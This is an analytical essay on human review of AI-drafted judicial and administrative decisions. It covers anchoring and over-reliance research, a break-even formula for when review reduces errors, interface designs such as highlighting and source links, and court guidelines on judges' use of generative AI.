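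Some direct evidence suggests that judges anchor too. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries up to 55 minutes to decide a simulated war crimes appeal and set a prison sentence. The researchers varied the precedent, how sympathetic the defendant was, and an arbitrary sentence length in the materials. Nielsen and colleagues cite the experiment because the arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. But the effect of precedent was barely detectable, so this doesn't show that the number had a large effect. The number was also not an AI's recommendation.

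Asking a model the same question again can expose an unstable answer, but it can also anchor the reviewer more firmly to a wrong one. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked three models the same question about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each, and looked for a common core in the 30 answers. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the exercise and also found the common core, but they warn that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They cite a study in which consistent wrong answers led users to doubt correct beliefs, and research that found people are more likely to believe a false statement they have seen repeatedly. Thirty matching answers from similar models are therefore much weaker evidence than thirty independent opinions.

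### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

Decision-makers may also follow an algorithm's advice more readily because it matches a stereotype they hold, which *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) calls selective adherence. The paper reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert.

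In three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's, even when other information cast doubt on the advice. In the second experiment, 904 participants from the general public showed selective adherence: they were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for officials at another time or in another country.

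The clearest over-reliance on automation appeared in studies of students, pilots and pathologists, whereas the civil servants tested did not favour the algorithm over a human expert. None of these experiments asked anyone to review a draft ruling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review field evidence that judges often override risk scores, which is another reason to be cautious about assuming that they will defer to a machine. The overrides may be justified. On a measure where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect prediction, six American pretrial tools scored only 0.64 to 0.73 in one review. Judges who have learned to distrust such scores may still defer to a fluent and mostly accurate draft.

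Liu and Li (2024), whose study Nielsen and colleagues discuss, observed judges in Shenzhen, China, who first decided a case and then asked an LLM to justify the outcome. The generated arguments always supported the decision, and Liu and Li concluded that judges could easily overlook errors that agreed with it. Several American judges also decide first and have AI draft afterwards. This protects the outcome from the draft's influence, but the judge already agrees with the reasons when she reads them, so a false quotation that supports her view will look less suspicious than one that undermines it.

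Each of these mechanisms suggests a different remedy. A reviewer who stops looking needs a reason to open the file. A reviewer who anchors on the draft needs to form her own view before she reads it, which is the purpose of cognitive forcing. Neither remedy helps much when the draft agrees with the view she already holds, and in that case she needs somebody to argue against it.

### When review makes decisions worse

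Suppose an agency uses a tool to draft 1,000 appeal decisions, and the tool gets 100 of them wrong, the error rate that Nevada's contract with Google would have allowed. Reviewers correct 40 of the 100, but they also change 18 of the 900 correct drafts into wrong ones, for instance by overruling a sound finding about a witness. That leaves 60 uncorrected errors and 18 new ones, so 7.8 per cent of the decisions are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review.

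In general, let *m* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right drafts that reviewers wrongly change. The final error rate is

*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*w*.

Now suppose the agency buys a better tool that gets only 4 per cent of drafts wrong. The remaining errors are harder to find, and reviewers who seldom see one look less carefully, so they correct only 10 per cent of the wrong drafts. They also introduce errors into fewer of the correct drafts, only 1 per cent. The final error rate is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.01, or 4.56 per cent. This is much lower than before, but higher than the 4 per cent the agency would have had if it had sent out the drafts unread.

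Review reduces errors only if people correct more drafts than they spoil, so *mc* must be greater than (1 − *m*)*w*. Dividing by *m* gives the break-even point:

*c* = (1 − *m*)*w* / *m*.

The fraction (1 − *m*) / *m* is the number of right drafts for every wrong one. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, a reviewer could spoil nine right drafts for each wrong one she could repair, and if 1 per cent are wrong, she could spoil 99. The share of errors that reviewers must catch therefore rises steeply as the tool improves.

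| Share of drafts that are wrong | Share reviewers must correct if they spoil 1% of right drafts | Share they must correct if they spoil 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 4% | 24% | 48% |
| 2% | 49% | 98% |
| 1% | 99% | Impossible |

All these figures are invented, and few courts or agencies could replace them with real ones. Counting the mistakes reviewers catch does not show how many they missed or introduced. To estimate *c* and *w*, an office would have to give reviewers a mix of sound drafts and drafts with known errors, without saying which were which, and examine the changes they made to both.

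Reviewers could be making harmful changes to drafts more often than they expect. Nielsen and colleagues cite research on judges who used a tool for predicting reoffending, in which only about 10 per cent of the judges predicted better than the tool. Most of the others would probably have predicted more accurately if they had overridden it less. Drafts may be different, because a judge who knows the file can see things the model missed.

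The calculation's most serious weakness is that it treats every error as equally bad. An asylum refusal that sends somebody back to prison is far worse, at least for the person concerned, than a grant to somebody who did not qualify. If the errors that reviewers correct are on average *g* times as serious as those they introduce, the break-even point falls to (1 − *m*)*w* / (*mg*). In the example with the better tool, the reviewers would have to catch 24 per cent of the errors if all were equally serious, but only 8 per cent if those they caught were three times as serious as those they introduced. They catch 10 per cent, so their review would be worthwhile in the second case. An agency could get the same benefit by directing its reviewers to the kinds of case where a mistake does the most harm.

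The formula also depends on knowing which drafts are wrong, and lawyers may disagree about that. It does not compare the tool with an official who works without one, whose error rate might be 3 per cent or 30 per cent.

Accountability is a separate reason for review. A worker who loses his benefit is entitled to a decision from somebody who has authority to make it and can answer for it, even if that person changes nothing in the draft. An agency could not meet that obligation by proving that its software makes fewer mistakes. But a reviewer who signs without reading provides little accountability and corrects no errors.

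### Do judges turn to AI in the hardest cases?

The arithmetic uses one error rate for every question, but the rate probably varies by question, and judges choose which questions to ask. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges may turn to LLMs most in close cases, when they are least able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

They borrow the idea from the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued in 1984 that close cases are overrepresented among those that reach judgment, because parties tend to settle when the likely winner is obvious. Similarly, a judge who can answer a question with a dictionary or a clear precedent doesn't need a chatbot. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Newsom spent "hours and hours (and hours)" considering whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the dictionaries unhelpful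 and then asked LLMs.

Nielsen and colleagues mean cases in which the judge cannot make up her mind, not cases that are merely long. People are tempted to hand over tedious tasks, but they may still know what a good result looks like. An undecided judge has no firm view with which to compare the answer, and the usual ways of checking it have already failed her. The answer may also be less stable. When the three researchers put the trampoline question to ChatGPT and Gemini, the models gave conflicting answers.

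If the hypothesis is right, tests on typical cases will understate how often a tool errs in use. Suppose a tool errs on 2 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones, and one question in ten is hard. It will err on 3.8 per cent of a representative sample. But if 80 per cent of the questions judges choose to ask it are hard, it will err on 16.4 per cent of all the questions they ask.

So far, the evidence that people rely more on AI when they are unsure comes mainly from fields other than law. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory study that found this pattern in people planning a trip, and research that found it in child protection workers using an algorithm. They acknowledge that nobody has studied it among judges. Newsom may have chosen two hard cases to demonstrate the method, since he sat on at least one other case about the meaning of a statute in the same period and did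 not use an LLM in it. Nielsen and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's confidence in a legal answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, so the questions a judge finds hard may not be the ones a model gets wrong.

American judges' reports of their own AI use suggest that tedium matters at least as much as doubt. They mostly use AI for legal research and document review, and Judge Rodriguez has it draft rulings in areas of law he knows well. That is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis. But "legal research" covers both finding a citation the judge half remembers and looking for help with a question she can't answer, and a survey of tasks can't distinguish the two.

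A court that already provides an AI tool could test this hypothesis fairly easily. After reading the papers and before using the tool, judges would record how sure they were of the outcome. The software would log when they opened it and what they asked. Researchers could then check whether the same judge used it more in the cases she was unsure about, allowing for the length of the file. If use rose with length and not with doubt, the hypothesis would be wrong. Published opinions that mention an LLM can't replace these logs, because judges decide which uses to publish.

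It would take an experiment to find out whether judges also rely on the tool too much in hard cases. Researchers could give judges easy and close cases, with LLM answers that sometimes misstated a precedent. A misstated precedent is an error whichever side deserves to win, so the researchers could count how many judges accepted it without settling the close case themselves. The results would also bear on a disagreement between two groups of scholars. Grimmelmann and colleagues think that a judge in a close case might use an LLM's answer as a gut check and learn from her reaction to it, while Nielsen and colleagues disagree. If judges accepted far more of the misstatements in close cases than in easy ones, that reaction would be a poor guide.

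## What should the software show the person who decides?

Judge Newsom almost certainly read his chatbots' answers in the ordinary chat window. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Branch (2024) described the dispute behind Newsom's first experiment. An insurer had refused to defend James Snell, a landscaper, in a lawsuit over a ground-level trampoline. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT leaned towards yes, while Bard called it a matter of opinion. Newsom took both to mean that the work might be landscaping, and printed the exchanges in an appendix. The court decided the case on another ground, so the answers did not affect the outcome.

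### What the chat window left out

A chat window shows one answer from one model. Newsom could not tell from it whether the answer would have been different if he had asked again, used another model, or waited for the next update.

Google replaced Bard with Gemini in February 2024, before the court published the opinion on 28 May. Newsom mentioned the replacement but did not say whether he had put his questions to Gemini. Nielsen and colleagues also found little in his appendix about when he had asked the questions.

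In March 2025 they put the trampoline question to GPT-4 and to Gemini 1.5, Bard's successor, using ChainForge, a free program that sends one question to several models as many times as the user wants. They began with one answer from each model, and the two answers contradicted each other. The researchers then collected ten answers from each. Eight of GPT-4's answers were yes and two leaned towards yes. All ten of Gemini's leaned towards no, and nine of them described such a trampoline as "generally not considered" landscaping. Setting both models to the same temperature did not change the result.

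Repeating the question to one model would therefore not have helped Newsom. Ten answers from either model would have suggested that the question was settled, and only comparing the two models showed that it wasn't. The rerun cannot establish whether Bard's original answer was typical, because nobody outside Google can query Bard any more. ChainForge also reaches the models through their programming interfaces, which may behave a little differently from the public chat sites.

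ChainForge saves the questions and all the answers in a time-stamped file that anybody can reload, and it can export them to a spreadsheet. Newsom presumably had to copy his exchanges into the appendix by hand. To use the program, a court needs an access key from each model's provider and has to pay for the queries, though the cost is low at this scale. The file preserves the answers, but a court can't rerun the questions on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

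### Several answers side by side

Newsom took more samples in *Deleon*. The Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier for less than a minute had "physically restrained" the cashier, a finding that would lengthen the recommended sentence. Earlier rulings bound the court, and Newsom wrote separately to argue that it should reconsider them. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* describes what he called "a humble little mini-experiment", which he ran after noticing that ChatGPT's wording varied. It produced the 30 answers in which he found a common core.

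The spread of a model's answers does not measure how far speakers disagree. Newsom welcomed the small differences between the answers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024), he reasoned that a survey of every speaker of American English would also produce differently worded answers with a shared core. But speakers differ because they have heard and used the phrase differently, while one model's answers differ because the program draws tokens at random. A lower temperature makes the model's answers more alike without changing how anybody speaks.

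Reading 30 answers closely is also hard work. Those in the rerun by Nielsen and colleagues came to more than 1,800 words. The researchers used an algorithm that groups sentences with similar wording and position in the answer, and gives each group a colour. Every answer contained a green passage defining restraint as limiting someone's movement by physical means. A second view prints repeated words in grey so that the differences stand out.

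A judge who looks only for what the answers have in common would miss some differences that matter to the case. All ten of Gemini's answers counted confinement, such as locking somebody in a room, and required that it be against the person's will, which none of GPT-4's answers mentioned. Only five of the 30 answers, four from Claude and one from Gemini, distinguished physical restraint from verbal orders or psychological pressure, although that distinction is close to what the court had to decide about a cashier at gunpoint.

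The display itself can mislead, because thirty green passages look like proof even when the models are consistently wrong. Nielsen and colleagues demonstrated the tool in their rerun but did not test whether judges decide better when they see many answers instead of one.

They would apply the same idea to drafting. CorpusStudio, a program for writers of academic papers, shows the writer about 25 sentences from earlier documents that resemble the one she is working on. It does not use an LLM to write text. A judge who rarely gets an antitrust case could use a similar program to see how colleagues have set out such opinions, but she would still have to write her own. She would save less time than with a finished draft.

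### Highlighting the file instead of summarising it

Unlike a summary, highlighting leaves the full text in front of the official. If the software overlooks the July hospital letter in the warehouse worker's file, the letter will be missing from a summary, but an official scrolling through a highlighted file may still come across it, unmarked.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared the two forms of help in an experiment with 206 American law students. Each student read three complaints and answered questions about their contents, such as which of a debt collector's actions might count as unfair practices. They also rated whether the plaintiff deserved to win. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both or neither. The highlighting was blue shading, darker on the words that had most influenced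 the model's summary.

Students with highlighting finished about 30 per cent faster than those without help, and no measure of quality fell. Summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

This is good evidence for highlighting but weaker evidence against summaries, because each summary in the experiment was a single sentence, for instance that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff because of his race. That is too little information to answer detailed questions. The Home Office's asylum summaries are much fuller, which might save more time but also do more harm.

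The experiment also excluded bad output. From 100 complaints, the researchers used only the 58 whose summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish. The students therefore never saw highlighting alongside a poor summary, and the study can't show what happens when the software shades the wrong paragraph. A parallel study with the same participants found that they divided their time among the sections of a document in the same way with and without highlighting, which somewhat eases the worry that readers skip pale passages. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, supplied the model and employed two of the researchers, under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom.

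The type of highlighting matters too. In an earlier trial with two specialists who reviewed summaries, the same shading cut the time per document from 148 to 83 seconds. A simpler version that marked the words also found in the summary saved no time.

Highlighting of this kind fits the definition of an AI-resilient interface fairly well, because the user can notice a mistake and recover from it without leaving the page. Nielsen and colleagues recommend a newer variant called GP-TSM, which uses an LLM to find the grammatical core of each sentence and prints the rest in lighter but still legible shades. If the model can't confidently split a passage, the program prints it all in ordinary black. Readers in tests answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately with GP-TSM, but those tests did not involve legal work.

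### Links from each claim to its passage

A reviewer who doubts a sentence in a summary needs to find the page it came from, and is more likely to look if that takes one click. The Home Office left page references out of its asylum summaries, while Learned Hand, the assistant being tested in Los Angeles, links its drafts to sources.

*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a reading program built around such links. The program turns a court judgment into a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the reasoning and a table of the evidence. The table separates what a party submitted from what the court accepted, two things lay readers often confuse. An icon beside each item opens the judgment at the right paragraph and highlights the relevant text. The surrounding paragraphs stay visible, so the reader can check whether the program has taken a sentence out of context.

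Sixteen people in China without legal training each read one 14-page theft judgment as an ordinary PDF and another in JudgmentLens, in varying order, and answered five questions about each.

| Average result | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Comprehension, marked out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 |
| Readers' own rating of their understanding, out of 7 | 3.95 | 5.45 |
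| Workload, out of 7 (lower is better) | 4.61 | 2.96 |

The difference in comprehension could be due to chance, but the other three differences are unlikely to be. Readers were clearly more confident that they had understood the judgment, but there is no clear evidence that they understood it better. A court that asked its judges whether they liked such a program would get similarly encouraging answers, which would not show whether the program improved their understanding.

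The study provides little evidence about catching errors, because the researchers had already checked the program's facts and links against the judgments. It also used finished judgments, in which a court has already settled the facts. A judge working from a case file has to choose between conflicting accounts, and a link to one doctor's report does not help her find another doctor's conflicting report.

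In a third task, participants read a judgment with the chatbot DeepSeek beside the PDF. They then compared all three methods. Thirteen of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently, yet participants rated the plain PDF the most verifiable, at 5.50 out of 7, against 4.63 for JudgmentLens and 3.63 for the chatbot. Both results may be right, since links make the program's output quicker to check, but only the original is unaffected by the program's choices. Some links were also imprecise, and one participant had to read several highlighted passages to find the relevant one.

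Participants had different problems with the chatbot. One did not know what to ask because they did not know which points were important. Another described going back to the PDF to check the AI's answer rather than to analyse the case. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as fair, because participants always used the chatbot last and on a different case. But a new asylum official with a search box is in much the same position as the first participant.

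### Explanations that persuade and explanations that can be checked

Explaining an AI's recommendations can lead people to accept more of its mistakes, although designers have often hoped that explanations would help users catch them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of product reviews or answer questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were on their own. Participants accepted the AI's recommendations more often when it explained them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

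This finding is worrying for anyone who signs a ruling drafted by an LLM, because such drafts are largely explanation. But the tasks were short, and most participants were not lawyers.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a reason for such results. It argues that an explanation helps people decide well only if it lets them verify the answer. If a program draws a route out of a maze, anybody can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't allow such a check. Suppose a draft says that the worker is not credible because his account changed. If it links to the two passages that supposedly conflict, the official can read them and decide for herself. A paragraph on the importance of consistent testimony would give her more to read without helping her check the claim.

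Kim and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with an LLM's help (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made people rely more on the LLM's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the software also gave sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. The last result somewhat supports showing users inconsistencies that a polished final answer would hide.

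### Showing how uncertain the answer is

A program could also mark the passages most likely to be wrong, so that a busy reviewer knows where to look. This requires a reliable signal, and a model's own confidence is a poor one in legal questions. JudgmentLens has an "AI Confidence" label, but it only describes how well the judgment's text supports an answer. A user who reads the label quickly could easily mistake it for the probability that the answer is correct.

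Warnings can also make people too suspicious. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people an LLM's advice on logic questions and numerical estimates, and tested several ways to reduce over-reliance, including highlighting uncertain parts of the advice. The methods reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people who distrust a machine more also reject more of its correct answers.

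Software that checks citations has a similar weakness. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a test of such programs on legal briefs into which researchers had inserted errors. The program that found the most errors caught 83 per cent of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. A clerk who follows up its warnings will soon learn to expect false alarms. The programs reliably found cases that did not exist, but were much worse at finding wrong page references and misdescribed rulings, which are also harder for the clerk to find.

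Williams, who works for an appellate court in New York, proposes a different basis for deciding how much to check: how often the tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. He examined the rules and guidance on AI that apply in New York's courts, but did not test any users. The rules tell lawyers and judges to understand a tool's limits and verify its output, and guidance for lawyers adds that the effort should match the tool and the task. They need evidence about the tool's failures to do this, but Williams found that nobody has it. Institutions rely instead on training, checklists and instructions to review carefully.

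When the technology division of New York's courts approves a tool, it certifies that the tool is technologically safe. It does not certify that the tool suits any particular task, though a judge who sees an approved tool on her screen may reasonably assume so.

Williams wants computer scientists to supply the missing evidence by maintaining public tests for specific legal tasks and building software that a court or legal aid office could use to run similar tests on its own confidential files. Each result would include the task, the kind of document, the jurisdiction and the version of the tool, because an error rate measured on short contracts may not hold for a 500-page scanned record.

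Software could show the reviewer such figures. The Home Office, for instance, could state above each asylum summary that specialists rejected 9 per cent of the summaries in its 2024 pilot and about 15 per cent of the 203 they checked after the full launch in 2026. It could add that the later check may have undercounted omissions. This notice would be less misleading than a confidence label that the model generates, and an official who saw it every day might be slower to assume that the summary is complete. But it would not show her which summaries are faulty, and she might stop reading it after a few weeks.

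The proposal is also hard to carry out. Williams models it on the software that lawyers use to pick out relevant documents before a trial, whose reliability courts have accepted for over a decade. The set of documents in those cases is fixed, and a person can label a sample as relevant or irrelevant to calculate the error rate. A summary's omissions are much harder to count. Williams concludes that reviewing the summary cannot reveal them even in principle, which is a strong reason for designs that keep the original text visible.

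### Making the user think before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing changes when the user sees the AI's suggestion or what she must do first, whereas the designs above change what she sees. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three versions with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping its flavour. In the first version, participants made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In the second, the AI's suggestion appeared only after a delay, and in the third, only if they asked for it.

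People in these groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion and an explanation straight away. Forcing did not eliminate over-reliance, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. In courts where judges choose their own tools, a vendor that adds a forcing step may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. An agency or a court that buys for everyone can require the step. It would be wise to measure both errors and satisfaction when testing the software, since satisfaction alone would favour a product without the step.

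A forcing step also has to suit the task. Someone can choose an ingredient and record that first choice in seconds, but an official can't usefully record a view of a disability claim until she has read a good part of the file. If she had to enter her view on the opening screen, she would be guessing, and the guess may do harm if she then feels bound to defend it.

### Will reviewers click through, and is any time left?

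People who click through cookie notices and software licences will probably do the same with a box that says "I have reviewed this summary". A written rule is not enough on its own either. Williams describes a Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output.

But a step is harder to skip if it requires something that only a person who has read the file could supply. The software could ask the official to enter the page on which the worker describes his injury, or to say which of two doctors examined him more recently. She can still type anything, and if the questions are always the same, she will find a quick way to answer them. Answers to short, varied questions about the points that decide the case would be harder to fake. This conclusion comes from reasoning about how such questions would work,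 since nobody seems to have tested them on officials over months of ordinary work.

Making the AI's output easier to check may work better than requiring people to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against its value, which suggests that a reviewer who won't search 50 pages for a statement may well click a link to it.

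The second half of the objection is about time. Williams cites the verification-value paradox, the argument that having to verify AI output by hand often leaves little net benefit. This is surely true for some tasks. If an official can confirm that a summary is complete only by reading the whole transcript, the summary saves her no time.

Other designs take no extra time. Students read faster with highlighting, and readers of JudgmentLens were faster with links available. A check that does take time can still leave some of the saving. The Home Office's pilot recorded a saving of 23 minutes per case. Suppose an official spends three minutes writing down what she thinks the claim depends on and ten minutes reading the linked passages and the pages around them. She would still save ten minutes. The three and ten minutes are invented, and the calculation assumes that the 23 minutes were not saved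 by skipping the reading. If they were, the check would restore work that the official should have been doing anyway, and the ministry would have to choose between having that work done and saving the time.

A court can also limit the extra steps to the requests where they are most useful. A judge who asks for a list of hearing dates does not need to record a provisional view first, but one who asks a chatbot to settle a close question of meaning may be at her most suggestible, if the hypothesis about hard cases is right. The software cannot detect how undecided she is, but it can at least roughly distinguish a request for dates from a request for a conclusion, and could show several models' answers only for the second. Users would then see each extra step less often and have less reason to get into the habit of clicking past it.

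## Which tasks may be handed to the machine, and who should go first?

A court has to decide which tasks judges may give to an LLM before it can have its software treat a request for dates differently from a request for a conclusion. Several courts and advisory bodies have issued guidance on this. They broadly agree that a person must decide the case but disagree about whether an LLM may draft the reasons.

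### Where official guidance draws the line

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, signed on 31 August 2026 by the chief judges of the province's four levels of court, recommend that judges not use generative AI for legal reasoning, for assessing facts or credibility, for determining the outcome, or for drafting any part of the analysis. Judges may consider using it to correct or translate their own text, to produce strictly descriptive summaries, and to find information in a specified document. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the courts felt some urgency because La Presse had revealed in March that a Quebec decision cited case law that did not exist.

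In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a binding policy on AI for its district courts. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* lists the policy's ten guidelines. Judges may not use AI to arrive at "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment", and may use only tools that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved. Violations can lead to disciplinary action, according to *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in the database of AI rules kept by Colombia's Universidad de los Andes.

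*Principles & practices for AI use in courts*, a guide from the US National Center for State Courts, sorts uses of AI by risk. It rates drafting an opinion as a moderate risk, like legal research, and requires a person to verify the result. The center produced the guide in a consortium with the research arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI software.

Four American judges, including Rodriguez and Schlegel, and the law professor Maura Grossman published their own guide in August 2026, which eDiscovery Today summarises in *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026). They encourage judges to use AI for routine orders but not for substantive reasoning.

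| Task | Quebec | Kerala | NCSC risk levels | Guide by four judges and a professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Possible, with conditions | Approved tools, under supervision | Minimal for routine tools such as word processing | Promising |
| Legal research | Only within documents the judge specifies | Approved tools, and the judge verifies every citation | Moderate | Promising for checking authorities |
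| Summarising evidence | Only if strictly descriptive | No separate rule | No example | Promising |
| Translation | The judge's own text, but not a draft judgment | A translator or judge must verify it | No example | Promising for a preliminary version |
| Weighing evidence and credibility | Judges should not | Judges may not | High if the output affects legal rights | Inappropriate |
| Drafting reasons | Judges should not | Judges may not use AI to "arrive at" a judgment | Moderate | Routine orders only |
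| Deciding the outcome | Judges should not | Judges may not | Unacceptable to automate decisions on life, imprisonment, family or housing | The judge must own every ruling |

Kerala's wording arguably doesn't cover a judge who has already decided and asks an approved tool to write up the result, since the judge didn't use the tool to arrive at the decision. The court probably meant to prohibit this too, because it justifies the rule by saying that judges are responsible for every part of a judgment.

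The NCSC's risk levels overlap. An eviction order drafted by an LLM is moderate risk because it is a draft, high risk because it affects legal rights, and perhaps unacceptable risk because it concerns housing. A judge's signature presumably stops the order from counting as automation, but then the classification depends on how carefully the judge reads the draft before signing.

American federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since 31 July 2025. It allows judges to use AI, FedScoop reported, and covers buying and securing the tools. The courts did not publish the guidance, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts described it in a letter to Senator Grassley. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, gives the main rules as that judges should not delegate core judicial functions and should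 independently verify AI output. Two judges could accept both rules and still disagree about whether writing the reasons for a decision is a core function. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who heads the federal task force on AI, expects further guidance within a year.

In England and Wales, the first guidance for judges, issued in December 2023, recommended against using chatbots for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. The October 2025 update, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, expands the warnings about hallucinations and biased training data and reminds judges not to enter private information into public tools. The judiciary has since added a statement on safeguards and governance, its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

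International bodies have written principles for many legal systems. The Council of Europe emphasises legal certainty, judicial independence with effective human control, transparency and traceability. UNESCO (2024) surveyed people who work in courts before drafting its guidelines, then put the draft out for public comment. A judge in any country could endorse such principles, but she would still need a local rule on whether she may ask generative AI for a draft.

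### When a summary is also a judgment

Quebec's guidelines contain the most careful attempt to separate help from judging. They allow a machine to assist with descriptive selection, which reports what somebody said, when and in what order, but not with normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible.

The distinction works well for searches. If an official asks for every passage where an asylum claimant mentions the police, anybody can check the answer against the transcript. It also works for a chronology if the judge has picked out the events herself, which is the only kind the guidelines allow.

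The distinction between descriptive and normative tasks works badly for summaries. A five-page summary of a 50-page interview leaves out most of what the claimant said, and leaving something out means treating it as unimportant. If the summary omits a second visit by the police, every statement in it may be true, but the selection is still normative. Telling the model not to interpret would not prevent this, because it cannot shorten a text without choosing what to keep. The guidelines require the judge to go back to the source, which could reveal the omission, but they acknowledge that this checking may cancel out the time saved.

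Confidentiality rules narrow the permitted uses further. Judges should not give a tool their draft judgments, their notes on a pending case, or data that identifies people. A judge would therefore have to remove names and other identifying details from a witness's testimony before asking a tool to summarize it. The chief judges attribute this caution partly to the lack of an approved, secure tool. At the Superior Court of Québec (2026), 22 volunteer judges tested nine AI assistants in Microsoft Teams from December 2025 to March 2026, for tasks such as translation, legislative research and legal citation. A secure tool would resolve the objection about confidentiality, but not the one about machine-written reasons.

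### What twelve British judges would keep for themselves

Official lists usually treat a task the same way in every court, but judges make finer distinctions. In *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) report on three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges: five from the Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from a county court.

Fact-finding was the clearest example. One participant said that trial judges could not rely on AI to set out the facts, because the facts may depend on who is telling the truth. The same participant saw a use for AI on appeal, where another court has already settled the facts, and found setting them out "extremely tedious." A judge who mostly handles trials put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary." By this reasoning, benefits officials and asylum caseworkers resemble trial judges,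 because nobody has settled the facts before the case reaches them.

The judges also valued the hearing. One said that people who lose can move on if they feel they had a fair hearing and understand why they lost. Another imagined society concluding that only a human may decide to take children from their family, even if AI would decide better. Making the model more accurate would not remove that objection. The groups also recognised that attitudes might change after 15 years of AI deciding everything else. Participants were much more relaxed about AI deciding a £500 dispute over a second-hand car. The argument about hearings also has less force in agencies that decide on paper, where the applicant never meets the official.

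Most of the Supreme Court justices said they write their own judgments. One has an assistant prepare a chronology or an analysis of the cases, but then reads the documents and cases personally. Other participants wanted more help. One complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, law and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write all of that and leave the judge to add the decision. Another was certain they would save 10 per cent of their time if AI could summarise the paperwork and suggest the right answer, which is the kind of help most likely to anchor the judge.

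These are the opinions of 12 people, only one of whom came from a county court, where judges hear large numbers of ordinary cases. Solovey and colleagues suggest that help with drafting makes more sense in the lower courts, which have more cases and less time to write. But these courts also settle disputed facts, so the judges who most need a draft often face the greatest risk in using one. A court could reduce that risk by letting AI draft the procedural history and the parties' arguments while the judge writes the findings on disputed evidence.

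### Can machine-written reasons be legitimate?

Several of the British judges doubted that AI reasons at all, however good its text looks. Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that fluent text doesn't prove legal reasoning, and they compare legal opinions with computer code. If a program works, it hardly matters how somebody produced it, but society accepts a judge's opinion because the judge worked through the legal materials to reach it.

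Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman defend using LLMs for a narrower task, interpreting disputed contract terms. They tried this in a series of case studies and concluded that the method is good enough for many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods. They also measured the probabilities that models assign to different answers, which gives more detail than a single reply.

Grimmelmann and colleagues object that a precise measurement can still measure the wrong thing. The probability that a model assigns to an answer may not reflect how the parties to a contract, or ordinary speakers, understood the words. They do not rule the method out permanently, and they discuss experimental validation and adversarial testing as ways its results could earn some authority, with consumer surveys in trademark cases as one example.

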